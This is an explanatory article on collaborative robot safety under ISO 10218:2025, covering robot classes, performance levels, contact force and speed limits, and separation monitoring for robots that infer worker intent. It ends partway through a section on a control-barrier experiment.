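# Industrial cobot safety and robots that infer what workers intend

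## What a collaborative robot is and how its safety is certified

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm sold for use beside people, without the fence that surrounds most industrial robots. At a bench in a gearbox plant, for example, a worker might press bearings into a metal housing while an arm on the other side holds the housing at a convenient angle. The arm also drives the screws while the worker reaches across for a seal. For part of every cycle, the worker's hands are within reach of the moving arm with no barrier between them, so the way the arm moves has to protect the worker. It must either touch too lightly to injure or slow and stop before contact.

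Some newer robots also estimate what the worker is about to do and adjust their behaviour to suit. Existing safety rules were developed around machines that repeat a program, so it is unclear whether anyone can certify these newer robots under them.

### Who answers for the bench

Three parties share responsibility for safety. The robot maker supplies the arm, its controller and any protective functions they contain. The integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working installation, adds the gripper, fixtures, program and any sensors, and assesses the risks of the whole installation. The employer runs the installation. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, addresses makers in Part 1 and integrators in Part 2. In Part 1, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) treats the robot as "partly completed machinery".

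OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* is a useful guide to the employer's duties. The US workplace safety regulator wrote it for its inspectors, and it still relies on the 2012 American edition. The integrator tests the installation on site, with the plant's own power supply and neighbouring machines, and the employer verifies the tests before the first start. The employer then has to keep the installation in the state that passed, by re-measuring how well the robot stops and comparing checksums of the safety settings, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a value. An employer that integrates its own robots also takes on the integrator's duties.

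### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

ISO published the first version of Part 1 in 2006 and the full two-part framework in 2011. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the 2011 edition defined a collaborative robot as a particular type of machine. The edition also listed four ways of working with one: the robot could stand still under monitoring while a person was in the shared space, a person could lead it by hand, it could keep its distance (speed and separation monitoring, SSM), or it could limit the force of any contact (power and force limiting, PFL). The list gave almost no technical detail, so an integrator could learn from it that contact was allowed, but not how hard that contact could be.

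ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, supplied the missing numbers, and integrators treated it as the standard in practice for nearly a decade. The February 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of it. Hartmann and colleagues write "fully" in one place, but the word in ISO's own introduction is "most", and according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the specification is expected to become a separate standard eventually. The formula for the separation distance is now binding, while the table of contact limits remains informative. Integrators who rely on limited contact must nevertheless now measure forces and pressures.

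Only three of the four methods still count as collaborative. The fourth, the monitored stop, remains in the standard as an ordinary safety function (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*).

The larger change is that ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" throughout Part 2, because an integrator can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. Each of its definitions includes the one before. A robot is the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. A robot system adds the gripper or other tool and its sensors. A robot application adds the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. The application is collaborative when a person and the moving robot share a task or workspace.

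The same arm can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it carries. ISO's examples are a box of paper tissues and a hot metal bolt. If the gearbox plant swaps a padded gripper for a bare screwdriver bit, it creates a new hazard without changing the robot. OSHA warns that even robots able to lift only 3 kg can be used in very dangerous applications.

The standard covers only workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people present are working adults. It covers an arm mounted on a mobile platform, but not the hazards of the platform's movement.

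### Two classes of robot

The 2011 edition held every industrial robot to the same reliability requirement, whether it was a car-body welder or a desktop arm. The 2025 edition has two classes. According to Ferraro and colleagues, who work at the Italian workers' insurance institute INAIL and used the final draft, a Class I robot must meet three conditions together:

- its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less;
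- the tool point can travel no faster than 250 mm per second;
- the arm can exert no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object.

These figures describe what the arm can physically do, so a stronger arm limited by software does not qualify. Any robot that does not meet every condition is Class II.

The force limit comes from experiments at the University of Mainz on when pressure starts to hurt. Fifty newtons was below the pain threshold for every part of the body tested. Over 0.5 cm², the smallest contact area in the draft's test method, that force produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is also below the threshold. Ferraro and colleagues asked for clarification because a table in the draft used 1 cm² instead, which would halve the calculated pressure.

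Class I is meant for very weak robots, and the vast majority of robots are expected to fall into Class II, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a technical article by a member of the ISO robotics committee. A cobot with 15 kg of moving parts is in Class II even if its owner programs it to move gently.

### Safety functions and performance levels

The class determines how reliable the robot's safety functions must be. A safety function is a function of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. On the gearbox bench, stopping the robot when a scanner detects a person too close is a safety function, but driving the screws to the right torque isn't, because a failure there would spoil a gearbox without hurting anyone. By Machine Design's count, Part 1 required only a few safety functions in 2011 and now requires more than 20.

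A separate standard, ISO 13849-1, grades the robot's safety functions. Its performance levels (PL) run from a to e, and each corresponds to a band of average probability of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if the protection is missing when someone needs it, so a robot that stops for no reason has failed safely.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Use in ISO 10218:2025 |
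|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Minimum for Class I robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Default for the emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Class II robots; default for the protective stop and the reduced-speed limit |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | – |

PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A single bench running continuously would average more than a century between such failures, but a thousand benches each working 4,000 hours a year could average up to four failures a year for each safety function. A failure harms someone only if they need the protection before anyone notices the failure.

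IBF Solutions explains that a designer can adopt the defaults in the table or justify a different level through a fuller risk assessment, which requires more paperwork.

For Class II robots, the maker can now reach PL d in two ways. The first, which used to be required, is an architecture called category 3. In practice this usually means two parallel channels, so that a single fault does not disable the function. The second is to show a failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about one failure in 2.3 million hours, with any architecture, so duplication is no longer compulsory.

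A robot's safety grade does not automatically apply to the whole installation. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a Class I arm whose protective stop reaches PL b and a gripper whose stop reaches PL c. If a safe stop needs both to work, the combination gets PL b at most under the standard's simplified method. Reaching PL d requires improving the arm itself, which is impossible if the maker chose the simplest architecture, with one channel and no self-checking. An integrator can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping the two functions independent, so that each retains its own grade. But the lighter rules for Class I makers may mean more work for integrators whose application turns out to be high-risk.

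All these rates describe random hardware faults, such as a relay welding shut, a sensor aging, or a memory cell flipping. Engineers can estimate how often these faults occur from component data, and can guard against them with duplication and self-tests. Design errors cause a different kind of failure, which engineers call systematic. Suppose the scanner's software fails to register a kneeling person because its programmer never considered a worker who kneels to pick up a dropped bearing. No component has failed, but every copy of the software will miss a kneeling person every time, and so will a second channel running the same code.

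ISO 13849-1 covers systematic failures in a separate clause from the hardware calculations, as DIN's contents list for the standard shows. Its remedies are mostly processes such as careful specification, reviews and testing, which do not produce a failure rate per hour. A writer in ELE Times who welcomed the end of compulsory duplication argued that systematic failures are the greater worry with complex technology. That seems right, especially for software that interprets people. A model that mistakes a reach for a retreat will usually be running on hardware that works properly, so the hardware failure rate of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour does not measure how often the model makes that mistake.

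### What "certified" can mean

ISO writes standards but does not certify anything. The phrase "certified to ISO 10218" in a cobot brochure therefore doesn't show who checked the robot or what they checked, and it may refer only to the maker's own declaration. In Europe, the robot maker declares that the arm, as partly completed machinery, meets the legal requirements that apply to it. The integrator makes a separate declaration for the finished machine and attaches the CE mark. In most cases, no outside body has to inspect the arm or the finished machine.

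Following the standard makes these declarations easier to defend. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), machinery built to the 2025 edition has had a "presumption of conformity" since 7 September 2026, meaning authorities initially assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The list that grants this presumption and the directive it is based on both lapse on 20 January 2027.

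A certificate from an independent testing body is stronger evidence, but it usually covers less. It might confirm that a safety controller, a laser scanner or the arm's own stop function reaches PL d. The testing body has not seen the gearbox bench and does not know what the gripper will hold.

Validation of the complete installation is the only step that covers the bench itself. The integrator checks each safety function in place and, where the design allows contact, measures the forces and pressures that a worker would feel. The 2025 edition requires more work at this stage. Hartmann and colleagues list what the instruction handbook must now contain, including the performance level and response time of every safety function and, for applications that permit contact, the contact areas and effective masses. They expect commissioning to take longer and cost more, even for simple applications.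 This validation is the most important check for the worker at the bench, but it describes the installation only as it was on the day of the tests.

### Updating an estimate and changing the model

A robot that adapts to people complicates that last point, but how much depends on what adapts. OSHA notes that artificial intelligence lets robot systems "adjust or change programming functions" in response to sensor input, a phrase that covers two quite different things.

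Suppose the worker will next fetch either a bearing from the left tray or a seal from the right, and the robot begins with even odds. In the robot's model, a short drift of the hand to the left is three times as likely when the worker wants the bearing as when the worker wants the seal. If each drift counts as separate evidence, one drift makes the odds 3 to 1 in favor of the bearing, a second makes them 9 to 1, and a third makes them 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. This is goal inference with a fixed model, because the robot updates its estimate of what the worker wants but not the factor of three.

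Online learning changes the factor. Suppose the software lowers it to two after a week with a worker who tends to drift left before reaching right. The same three drifts now give odds of 8 to 1, or about 89 percent. If the robot fetches a part only when the probability reaches 95 percent, it would have moved last week but waits today, although the worker did the same thing.

A fixed model can behave differently with each worker and still be the same model that the integrator validated. A tester can replay a thousand recorded reaches through it before delivery, and it will give the same outputs for those reaches a year later. It may still make systematic errors, like the scanner that misses kneeling workers. If the model learns online, the test results describe only the version before its first update. A checksum over the model's parameters would show that something had changed, but not whether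 the change mattered.

A robot that keeps a running average of each worker's pace is updating an estimate rather than learning online, provided that its designers built pace into the model as a quantity to estimate and tested the full range of values. If the supplier trains a new model elsewhere and installs it overnight, that is a change to the machine rather than online learning, and somebody has to decide whether the old validation still holds.

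### Where inference can sit

The consequences of a wrong guess also depend on how the robot uses it. The robot may use its guess to choose a task, for example by inferring that the worker wants the bearing and bringing the matching housing. A mistake here wastes time and perhaps startles someone. The robot may instead use its guess to plan its motion, predicting the path of the worker's arm and planning its own path around it. A wrong prediction then brings the two closer together, and the safety functions have to intervene more often.

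The third use is to decide whether a motion is safe. If the robot keeps its speed because it predicts that the worker will step back, a wrong prediction removes the worker's protection. The inference is then part of a safety function, so it needs a performance level like any other part. It also needs a separate argument about systematic errors, because a failure rate can't account for them.

Inference used to choose tasks or plan motions mostly needs no safety case, because independent safety functions back it up. However, ISO defines the task program as part of the application, and the integrator measured contact forces at the places where that program could bring arm and worker together. A robot that picks its own tasks and paths may bring them together somewhere else, for instance with the worker's hand between the housing and the edge of the bench. Every safety function could then work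 as designed, but at settings that nobody had checked for that spot.

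## Power and force limiting where contact is allowed

Power and force limiting (PFL) has to keep contact tolerable, such as when a hand is caught between the housing and the edge of the bench. Each body part has its own limit, and the arm usually has to slow down to stay below it. To see by how much, suppose the moving parts of the arm at the gearbox bench weigh 20 kg, and the gripper and the housing it holds weigh another 2 kg.

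### Free and trapped body parts

The integrator first lists the foreseeable contacts. At this bench, the arm may hit the back of the worker's hand in open air as the worker reaches for a seal. The housing may hit the worker's chest as the worker leans in. The arm may lower the housing onto a hand resting on the bench.

Engineers call contact unconstrained when the body part can move away, as a hand in open air or a leaning chest can, and constrained when it can't, as with a hand on a bench. The force limits also depend on how long the contact lasts. A collision starts with a short peak of force, and the first half second counts as transient contact. Any force that persists after that, such as a steady squeeze, counts as quasi-static.

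According to Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper on how people interpret the specification of that name, the 2016 specification mixed up these two distinctions. It first describes quasi-static contact as contact with a body part that cannot recoil, but later adds that the force must last. This makes it unclear how to classify a common case, in which the arm pins a hand, detects the collision and backs off within half a second. The paper quotes a white paper from the testing group TÜV Austria that would count this as transient contact, which has a force limit twice as high as quasi-static contact.

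Descriptions of the 2025 edition differ. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) is based on the final draft and describes constrained and unconstrained contacts, each with a transient and a quasi-static phase. IBF Solutions still equates quasi-static contact with clamping and transient contact with a push. An integrator who follows IBF's description could reach a different limit for a hand that the arm pins and then releases.

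### From pain thresholds to limits

The limits for each body part came from research by Germany's statutory accident insurers. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, published by their umbrella body, DGUV, its research institute, IFA, first searched the literature for injuries caused by mechanical loads. IFA then drew up provisional limits for impact, pinching force and surface pressure, which later went into ISO/TS 15066. The University of Mainz, whose measurements also underlie the 50-newton cap on Class I robots, used a small angular plunger to map the pressures at which volunteers began to feel pain.

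The Mainz tests covered only slow pressing, so Fraunhofer IFF, an applied research institute in Magdeburg, also tested impacts. Between 2015 and 2019 it tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and with an algometer, an instrument that presses on the body with a measured force. It used the results to calculate transient and quasi-static limits for all 29 body parts in the specification (Fraunhofer IFF, 2021).

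DGUV distinguishes the point where pressure becomes painful from the point where swelling or a small bruise appears. The ISO limits are based on pain, specifically the "75th percentile of pain threshold", according to DGUV's slides *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (2024). If that phrase has its usual meaning, three quarters of the people tested began to feel pain at a lower load, so a contact right at the limit would hurt most people a little.

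The same contact may hurt some people more than others. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men, so their results are weak evidence about women or older workers. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* cites evidence that obese people feel pain at significantly lower pressures, and notes that the type of load and the size of the contact surface also matter. ISO (2016) expected its limit values to change in future editions.

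*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the table for twelve body regions. The force limits range from 65 newtons for the face to 220 newtons for the thighs and knees. Hands and fingers have a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The chest has the same force limit, but a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg.

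These quasi-static limits double for the first half second of contact, as Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) explain in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, so the peak force allowed on either the hand or the chest is 280 newtons. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same two values, 140 and 280 newtons, for the back of the hand.

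### From force to speed

The speed limit comes from treating a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring is the worker's flesh, with stiffness k. The masses are the body part and the robot, which combine into a single reduced mass:

m = 1 / (1/m_human + 1/m_robot)

If they collide at relative speed v, the energy available to compress the flesh is ½mv². A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal and solving for speed gives the limit:

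v = F / √(m k)

The specification calculates the robot's mass as half the moving mass of the arm plus the whole payload. Halving the arm's mass roughly accounts for parts near the base moving less than the gripper. The arm at the bench therefore counts as 20/2 + 2 = 12 kg.

The reduced mass for contact with the free hand is 1/(1/0.6 + 1/12), or 0.571 kg. With a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the speed limit is 280/√(0.571 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per second. The same calculation for the chest gives a reduced mass of 9.23 kg and a limit of about 0.58 metres per second.

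The arm can move faster near a hand than near a chest, even though the chest is softer and can absorb three times as much energy before the force reaches 280 newtons. This is because the hand is so light that the arm knocks it aside, and only about 5 percent of the arm's kinetic energy goes into compressing it. The chest is heavier, so the share is 77 percent.

The hand on the bench cannot move aside, and ISO/TS 15066 gives no formula for this case. Kirschner et al. and Svarny et al. both approximate it by treating the human mass as infinite, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's 12 kg.

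| Contact | Reduced mass | Force limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 0.57 kg | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Free chest | 9.23 kg | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |
| Trapped hand, arm backs off within half a second | 12 kg | 280 N | 0.30 m/s |
| Trapped hand, arm keeps pressing | 12 kg | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |

The speed limit for a hand trapped against the bench is therefore one ninth of the limit for a free hand. If the arm came down on a trapped hand at the free-hand limit of 1.35 metres per second, the formula predicts a force of about 1,280 newtons. For each stretch of the path, the integrator has to use the lowest limit for any contact possible there. Where the worker can lean in, the integrator can't use the free-hand limit because the chest limit is lower.

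The formula also limits relative speed, so the arm must move more slowly when the worker moves toward it. If the worker's hand approaches at 1 metre per second, the arm can move toward the hand at no more than 0.35 metres per second. A measuring instrument bolted to a table cannot reproduce the hand's movement, a limitation Svarny and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests.

### Measuring a contact on site

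The integrator starts with the calculated speed, then must measure the force of real contact. A separate specification, ISO/PAS 5672, describes the methods (ISO, 2023). The measuring instrument imitates the body part. The one Svarny and colleagues used has a spring as stiff as a hand, covered with a layer of damping material, and measures forces up to 500 newtons with an error of at most 3 newtons. A pressure sensor can show how the force spreads over the contact area.

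To test contact with a trapped hand, the integrator fixes the measuring instrument to the bench where the hand would be and runs the arm into it. The peak force in the first half second must stay below 280 newtons, and the force after that must stay below 140 newtons. Free contact, in which the hand can move away, is harder to reproduce because a fixed instrument behaves like a trapped hand. Under the specification, the integrator can either use an instrument whose measuring unit can move away or convert the reading from a fixed one.

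IFA's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) reports that the maximum force recorded for the same load typically differed by 5 to 10 percent between instruments from different makers. At the 280-newton limit, that is a difference of 14 to 28 newtons, so a load that reads 270 newtons on one instrument could read above the limit on another.

The tool and workpiece have to be on the arm during the test, because the speed limit depends on their full weight but only half of the arm's. Raising the payload from 2 kg to 5 kg lowers the limit for a hand under steady pressure from 0.15 to 0.13 metres per second, and the chest limit from 0.58 to 0.54. The shape of the tool and workpiece matters even more, since a corner concentrates an otherwise harmless force on a few square millimetres of skin. ISO's 2025 edition therefore has separate clauses on payload settings and tool shape.

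In their trials, Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find an acceptable speed for one body part at one position. For two body parts at three positions, the total came to about 5.2 hours, and changing the program or gripper can mean repeating the process. The researchers concluded that repeated validation makes flexible collaborative workspaces uneconomical.

### Where the contact model fails

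Skipping the measurements would be risky because the formula can be very wrong. Kirschner and colleagues used it to calculate speeds for four commercial cobots hitting a trapped hand, where the limit is 280 newtons, and then measured the force. A Techman TM5 moving at the calculated 0.28 metres per second hit with 427 newtons about 36 cm from its base, and with 292 newtons 20 cm farther out. The team had no figure for the weight of the robot's moving parts, so it used the weight of the whole robot, which should have made the calculated speeds lower than necessary. But for contact with the back, the formula mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 newtons.

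Svarny and colleagues found a similar pattern in 934 impacts with a Universal Robots UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa. At the same speed, the impact force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another, and was generally higher close to the base and low down. The estimate of half the moving mass plus payload doesn't change with position, so it cannot account for this variation.

A more accurate quantity is the reflected mass m, the mass someone would feel when pushing the arm in a particular direction. For a unit direction u, 1/m = uᵀJM⁻¹Jᵀu, where M describes how the arm's mass resists movement at its joints and J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. Both M and J depend on the arm's posture. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) argues that the ISO figure can greatly overestimate the robot's mass, which slows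 the robot for no benefit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes how an arm with a spare joint can take postures that reduce its reflected mass in the likely direction of impact.

But using a more accurate mass doesn't fix the model, and it can make contact less safe. For a Franka Emika arm, Kirschner and colleagues calculated an ISO mass of 5.54 kg and a reflected mass of 2.9 kg. Using the reflected mass raised the permitted speed against a trapped hand from 0.40 to 0.55 metres per second, and the measured force at the nearer position rose from 289 to 413 newtons. They suggest that a usable model would also need to include how quickly the robot senses a contact and how far it travels while braking.

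The controller's reaction to a collision can determine whether the limit for transient contact or the one for steady pressure applies. In Svarny and colleagues' tests, the UR10e bounced back from the instrument so quickly that only transient contact occurred, while the KUKA kept oscillating against it. At a favourable spot, 0.8 metres from the base and 0.4 metres above it, the UR10e could move at 0.36 metres per second and stay within 280 newtons. The formula with the steady-pressure limit would have held it to 0.13 metres per second everywhere. An integrator who uses the higher speed is relying on the controller software to make the arm bounce back.

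A flat speed cap doesn't avoid these problems. Thumm and colleagues read the final draft of the 2025 edition as treating any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, and object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed. The ISO formula supports their objection for trapped hands. At 0.25 metres per second, a robot with an effective mass above about 4.2 kg exerts more than 140 newtons, and one above about 16.7 kg exerts more than 280. The arm at the gearbox bench would reach 237 newtons, which is acceptable only if it releases the hand in time.

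### Sharp edges and free hands

The limits work least well for screwdrivers, sheet metal and other things that a robot at an assembly bench might hold. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* that the limits are based on tests with blunt contacts of at least 1 cm². The researchers dropped a wedge, a sharp corner and a 1.5 mm sheet onto pig dew claws (351 impacts) and chicken drumsticks (117 impacts), which stood in for a trapped human hand.

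The corner cut chicken skin at an average of 78 newtons, well below the 140-newton limit for a hand. It cut pig skin at an average of 496 newtons, but with a spread of 391, so some of those cuts probably also happened within the limits. Human skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 mm thick. Chicken skin is thinner, while pig skin ranges from 1 to 6 mm and heat treatment during slaughter toughens it. The force needed to cut human skin may lie between the two, but only tests on human tissue could establish that. Until then, the chicken results are reason enough not to treat 140 newtons as safe for a sharp tool.

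Contact with sharp tools may sometimes be acceptable. The same team drove a Phillips screwdriver into pig claws at 0.1 metres per second, and the edge of a circuit board into them at 0.2 metres per second, using arm postures that kept the effective mass below 2 kg. The impacts left imprints but no cuts or deeper injuries. For the gearbox arm, which drives screws, this suggests that moving slowly near the bench, in a posture that keeps effective mass low, could matter more than the force reading.

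Contact is much less dangerous when the hand is free to move than when it is trapped. For *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum representing the robot into a second pendulum that carried a pig's foot and could swing away. They ran 720 impacts with robot masses of about 3 to 9 kg and speeds up to 2 metres per second. The masses and speeds that caused injury were more than double those in the earlier tests on trapped claws.

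Thumm and colleagues cite this experiment for a larger difference, of 5 to 20 times in impact speed and up to 20 times in force. "More than double" is the safer figure because Kirschner and colleagues give it themselves. They also advise against comparing the forces in their two studies, because the sensors had different ranges and sampling rates.

A sharp corner can still cut a free hand. In impacts at up to 1 metre per second, it cut the skin in 25 percent of cases with the lighter human pendulum and 32 percent with the heavier one. Below 0.5 metres per second, cuts occurred only with the corner and the heavier pendulum, in 17 percent of cases. The 1.35 metres per second that the formula gives for a free hand is therefore suitable only for blunt contact. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) extends this research to shearing contact with hands and fingers, in which an edge drags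 across the skin.

The ISO mass of 0.6 kg for the hand may be too low, because the hand is attached to an arm. The lighter pendulum represented the hand and forearm together, at about 2.6 kg. Using that mass in the formula lowers the free-hand limit at the gearbox bench from 1.35 to 0.70 metres per second. The chest limit is still lower, so the change would matter only where the worker can reach in with their hands but cannot lean in.

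### When the robot chooses its own movements

The formula doesn't use the robot's estimate of what the worker wants. If the robot wrongly infers that the worker needs a bearing and swings its arm toward the left tray, the arm hits a hand there no harder than it would after a correct inference at the same speed. Power and force limiting therefore doesn't require proof that the robot infers workers' intentions correctly, as long as an independent safety function enforces the speed limit.

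But someone must assess the contact beforehand, and an adaptive robot can change almost everything the assessment relied on. A lower route to the same tray may turn a free contact into a trapped one and cut the speed limit from 0.58 to 0.15 metres per second. A higher route may bring the housing level with the worker's face, which has the lowest force limit in the table. Picking up a heavier part raises the robot's effective mass, and folding its elbow differently can change the force even if the gripper follows the same path.

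The simplest solution is to limit the robot to a fixed list of movements, each with its own tool and workpiece, and to assess every one. Goal inference can then select the next movement but cannot add new ones. Even online learning would be acceptable as far as contact forces are concerned, if it changed only the robot's preferences among the listed movements. However, measurement time grows with the list. Kirschner and colleagues estimated 5.2 hours for three positions and two body parts. If each movement took that long, ten separate movements would take about 52 hours, and a new gripper could mean repeating the measurements.

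If the robot plans its own paths, the integrator can assume the worst contact everywhere. For this arm, that means treating every contact as a trapped hand and moving at no more than 0.15 metres per second, or slower if measurements show that the arm hits harder in some postures. A 60 cm movement would take at least four seconds, compared with about one second at the chest limit. Many employers would probably find the robot too slow to be worth having.

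A less drastic option is to set safety-rated boundaries that keep the arm away from the bench surface and other places where it could trap someone, so that the free-contact limits apply elsewhere. A force map can reduce the number of measurements needed. Svarny and colleagues fitted one for the UR10e from nine positions and three speeds, and across its test points it never underestimated the force by more than 3.6 percent. But it covered only downward movement and contact by one part of the arm, and they did not expect it to hold for other directions or arm configurations. A planner that can approach from any side would take the arm outside the map. Thumm and colleagues instead check during operation whether each possible contact could trap the worker, and they limit the arm's energy accordingly.

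Kirschner and colleagues estimate that if a robot could tell a finger from the back of a hand before a collision, it could in theory move up to eight times faster, provided skin imprints are acceptable. But recognising the body part would then be part of the safety function. If the robot misidentified a finger as the back of a hand, it would hit the finger at a speed meant for the sturdier body part.

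## Speed and separation monitoring as a worker approaches

In speed and separation monitoring (SSM), a sensor tracks the distance between worker and robot, and the controller slows or stops the arm while there is still room. If the robot always stops before contact, it doesn't need to tell a finger from the back of a hand. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes sensing by external observer systems built into the workcell. The arm can therefore be a fast, heavy industrial robot that would badly injure anyone it hit at full speed.

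### The distance a robot needs

The protective separation distance is the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 adds up six terms, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the worker can travel while the robot reacts and brakes.
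- Sr is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, before the brakes act.
- Ss is the robot's braking distance.
- C is an allowance for intrusion, because part of the body can pass the sensor's boundary before the sensor registers it.
- Zd and Zr cover errors in the measured positions of the worker and the robot.

The intrusion allowance depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, which is a row of parallel beams, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the allowance as C = 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. A curtain that detects objects as small as 30 mm needs an allowance of 128 mm.

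*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses values for a UR10e arm that can serve as a worked example. The worker walks toward the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. A single allowance of 0.25 metres covers intrusion and measurement error. If the arm is moving at 1 metre per second, it needs 0.4 seconds to brake, so the worker keeps walking for 0.55 seconds, including the reaction time, before the arm stops.

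| Term | Robot at 0.5 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 0.56 m | 0.88 m | 1.52 m |
| Robot travel during reaction | 0.08 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Braking distance | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| Allowance for intrusion and uncertainty | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Protective separation distance | 0.94 m | 1.48 m | 2.87 m |

The distance the person travels is the largest term at all three speeds. The 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices, which also sets 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. With the higher value, the distance for a robot moving at 1 metre per second grows to 1.70 metres.

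A controller can also calculate the highest permitted speed from the measured distance. With the same values, the arm may move at up to 1 metre per second when the worker is 1.48 metres away and up to 0.56 metres per second when the worker is 1 metre away. It must be stationary when the worker is 0.49 metres away.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, a paper whose full title calls its safety framework "ISO/TS 15066–Compliant", points out that the reaction time has to be the worst case, including slow software and hardware faults. Yet its framework leaves out the braking distance, on the grounds that its main aim is to avoid stopping the robot. In the example, this would take 0.20 metres off the 1.48, and the worker would need that distance if the robot did have to stop. The word "compliant" in a title is therefore weak evidence that a system follows the whole formula.

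### What a prediction would save

Human travel accounts for 0.88 of the 1.48 metres, so it is the obvious term to reduce. Suppose the robot at the gearbox bench predicts that the worker, who is pressing in a bearing, will stand still for the next half second. The human travel term then drops to zero, and the required separation falls to 0.60 metres. Drawn as a circle on the floor, the protected area shrinks from 6.9 to 1.1 square metres.

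Now suppose the worker turns and walks toward the arm just as the gap reaches 0.60 metres. The monitor triggers a stop at once, but the gap shrinks by 0.39 metres during the 0.15 seconds of reaction time. The remaining 0.21 metres closes in less than a tenth of a second, which gives the brakes little time to slow the robot. They collide with the robot still moving at about 0.79 metres per second and the worker walking toward it at 1.6 metres per second.

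The worker and the robot have a relative speed of 2.39 metres per second. For an arm as heavy as the one at the gearbox bench, the limit for contact with the chest was 0.58 metres per second. At the higher speed, the same contact formula gives a force of about 1,150 newtons, four times what the specification allows. A robot that relies on separation may have no force limiting if that separation fails.

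### A barrier that extrapolates the worker's movement

In a June 2026 paper, Parma and colleagues tried an approach between assuming the worst case and guessing the worker's intentions. Their controller measures the worker's speed and acceleration along the line to the robot, and treats the acceleration as constant for the time the robot would need to stop.

The controller is built around a control barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the system is in a safe state. Here it is

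h = d_min − C

where C is the 0.25-metre allowance and d_min is the smallest gap the controller predicts if the robot starts an emergency stop now. To find d_min, the controller lets the robot carry on for 0.15 seconds and then brake, while the worker keeps accelerating or slowing at the present rate. The gap can be smallest only at the start, at the end of the reaction time, when the robot has stopped, or at a moment when both are moving at the same speed along the line between them. The program needs to check only those few moments, which makes it fast enough to run 500 times a second.

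A second rule limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The published setting for γ is 9.65 per second. With 10 cm left, the margin h may shrink by at most 0.97 metres per second. With 1 cm left, the limit is about 0.1 metres per second, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. The arm therefore slows gradually as it approaches the boundary instead of running into it and halting. A solver looks for joint accelerations that satisfy the rule for every relevant pair of points on the worker and the robot.

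The researchers built two controllers on this barrier. Method I changes the planned movement as little as possible, but it may leave the planned path in any direction to get away from the worker. Method II can also slow down along the path, and it limits how far each joint may stray. The paper gives that limit as 4.43 radians (about 250 degrees) for the first two joints and two to four times as much for the others, so either the figure is a misprint or the limit hardly restricts the arm.

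The arm keeps to its path partly for safety. An arm that dodges freely can hit a fixture, and Parma and colleagues note that it can also confuse the worker. In their plots, Method I's detours took the arm into the worker's space.

### Forty-one laps or 789

The test robot hung from the ceiling and repeated a pick-and-place task. A ZED 2 stereo camera tracked 18 points on the worker's body, and a combined radar and camera sensor cross-checked the worker's position. The baseline controller never left its path and set its speed by the ordinary formula. The simulation ran all three controllers against the same recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours.

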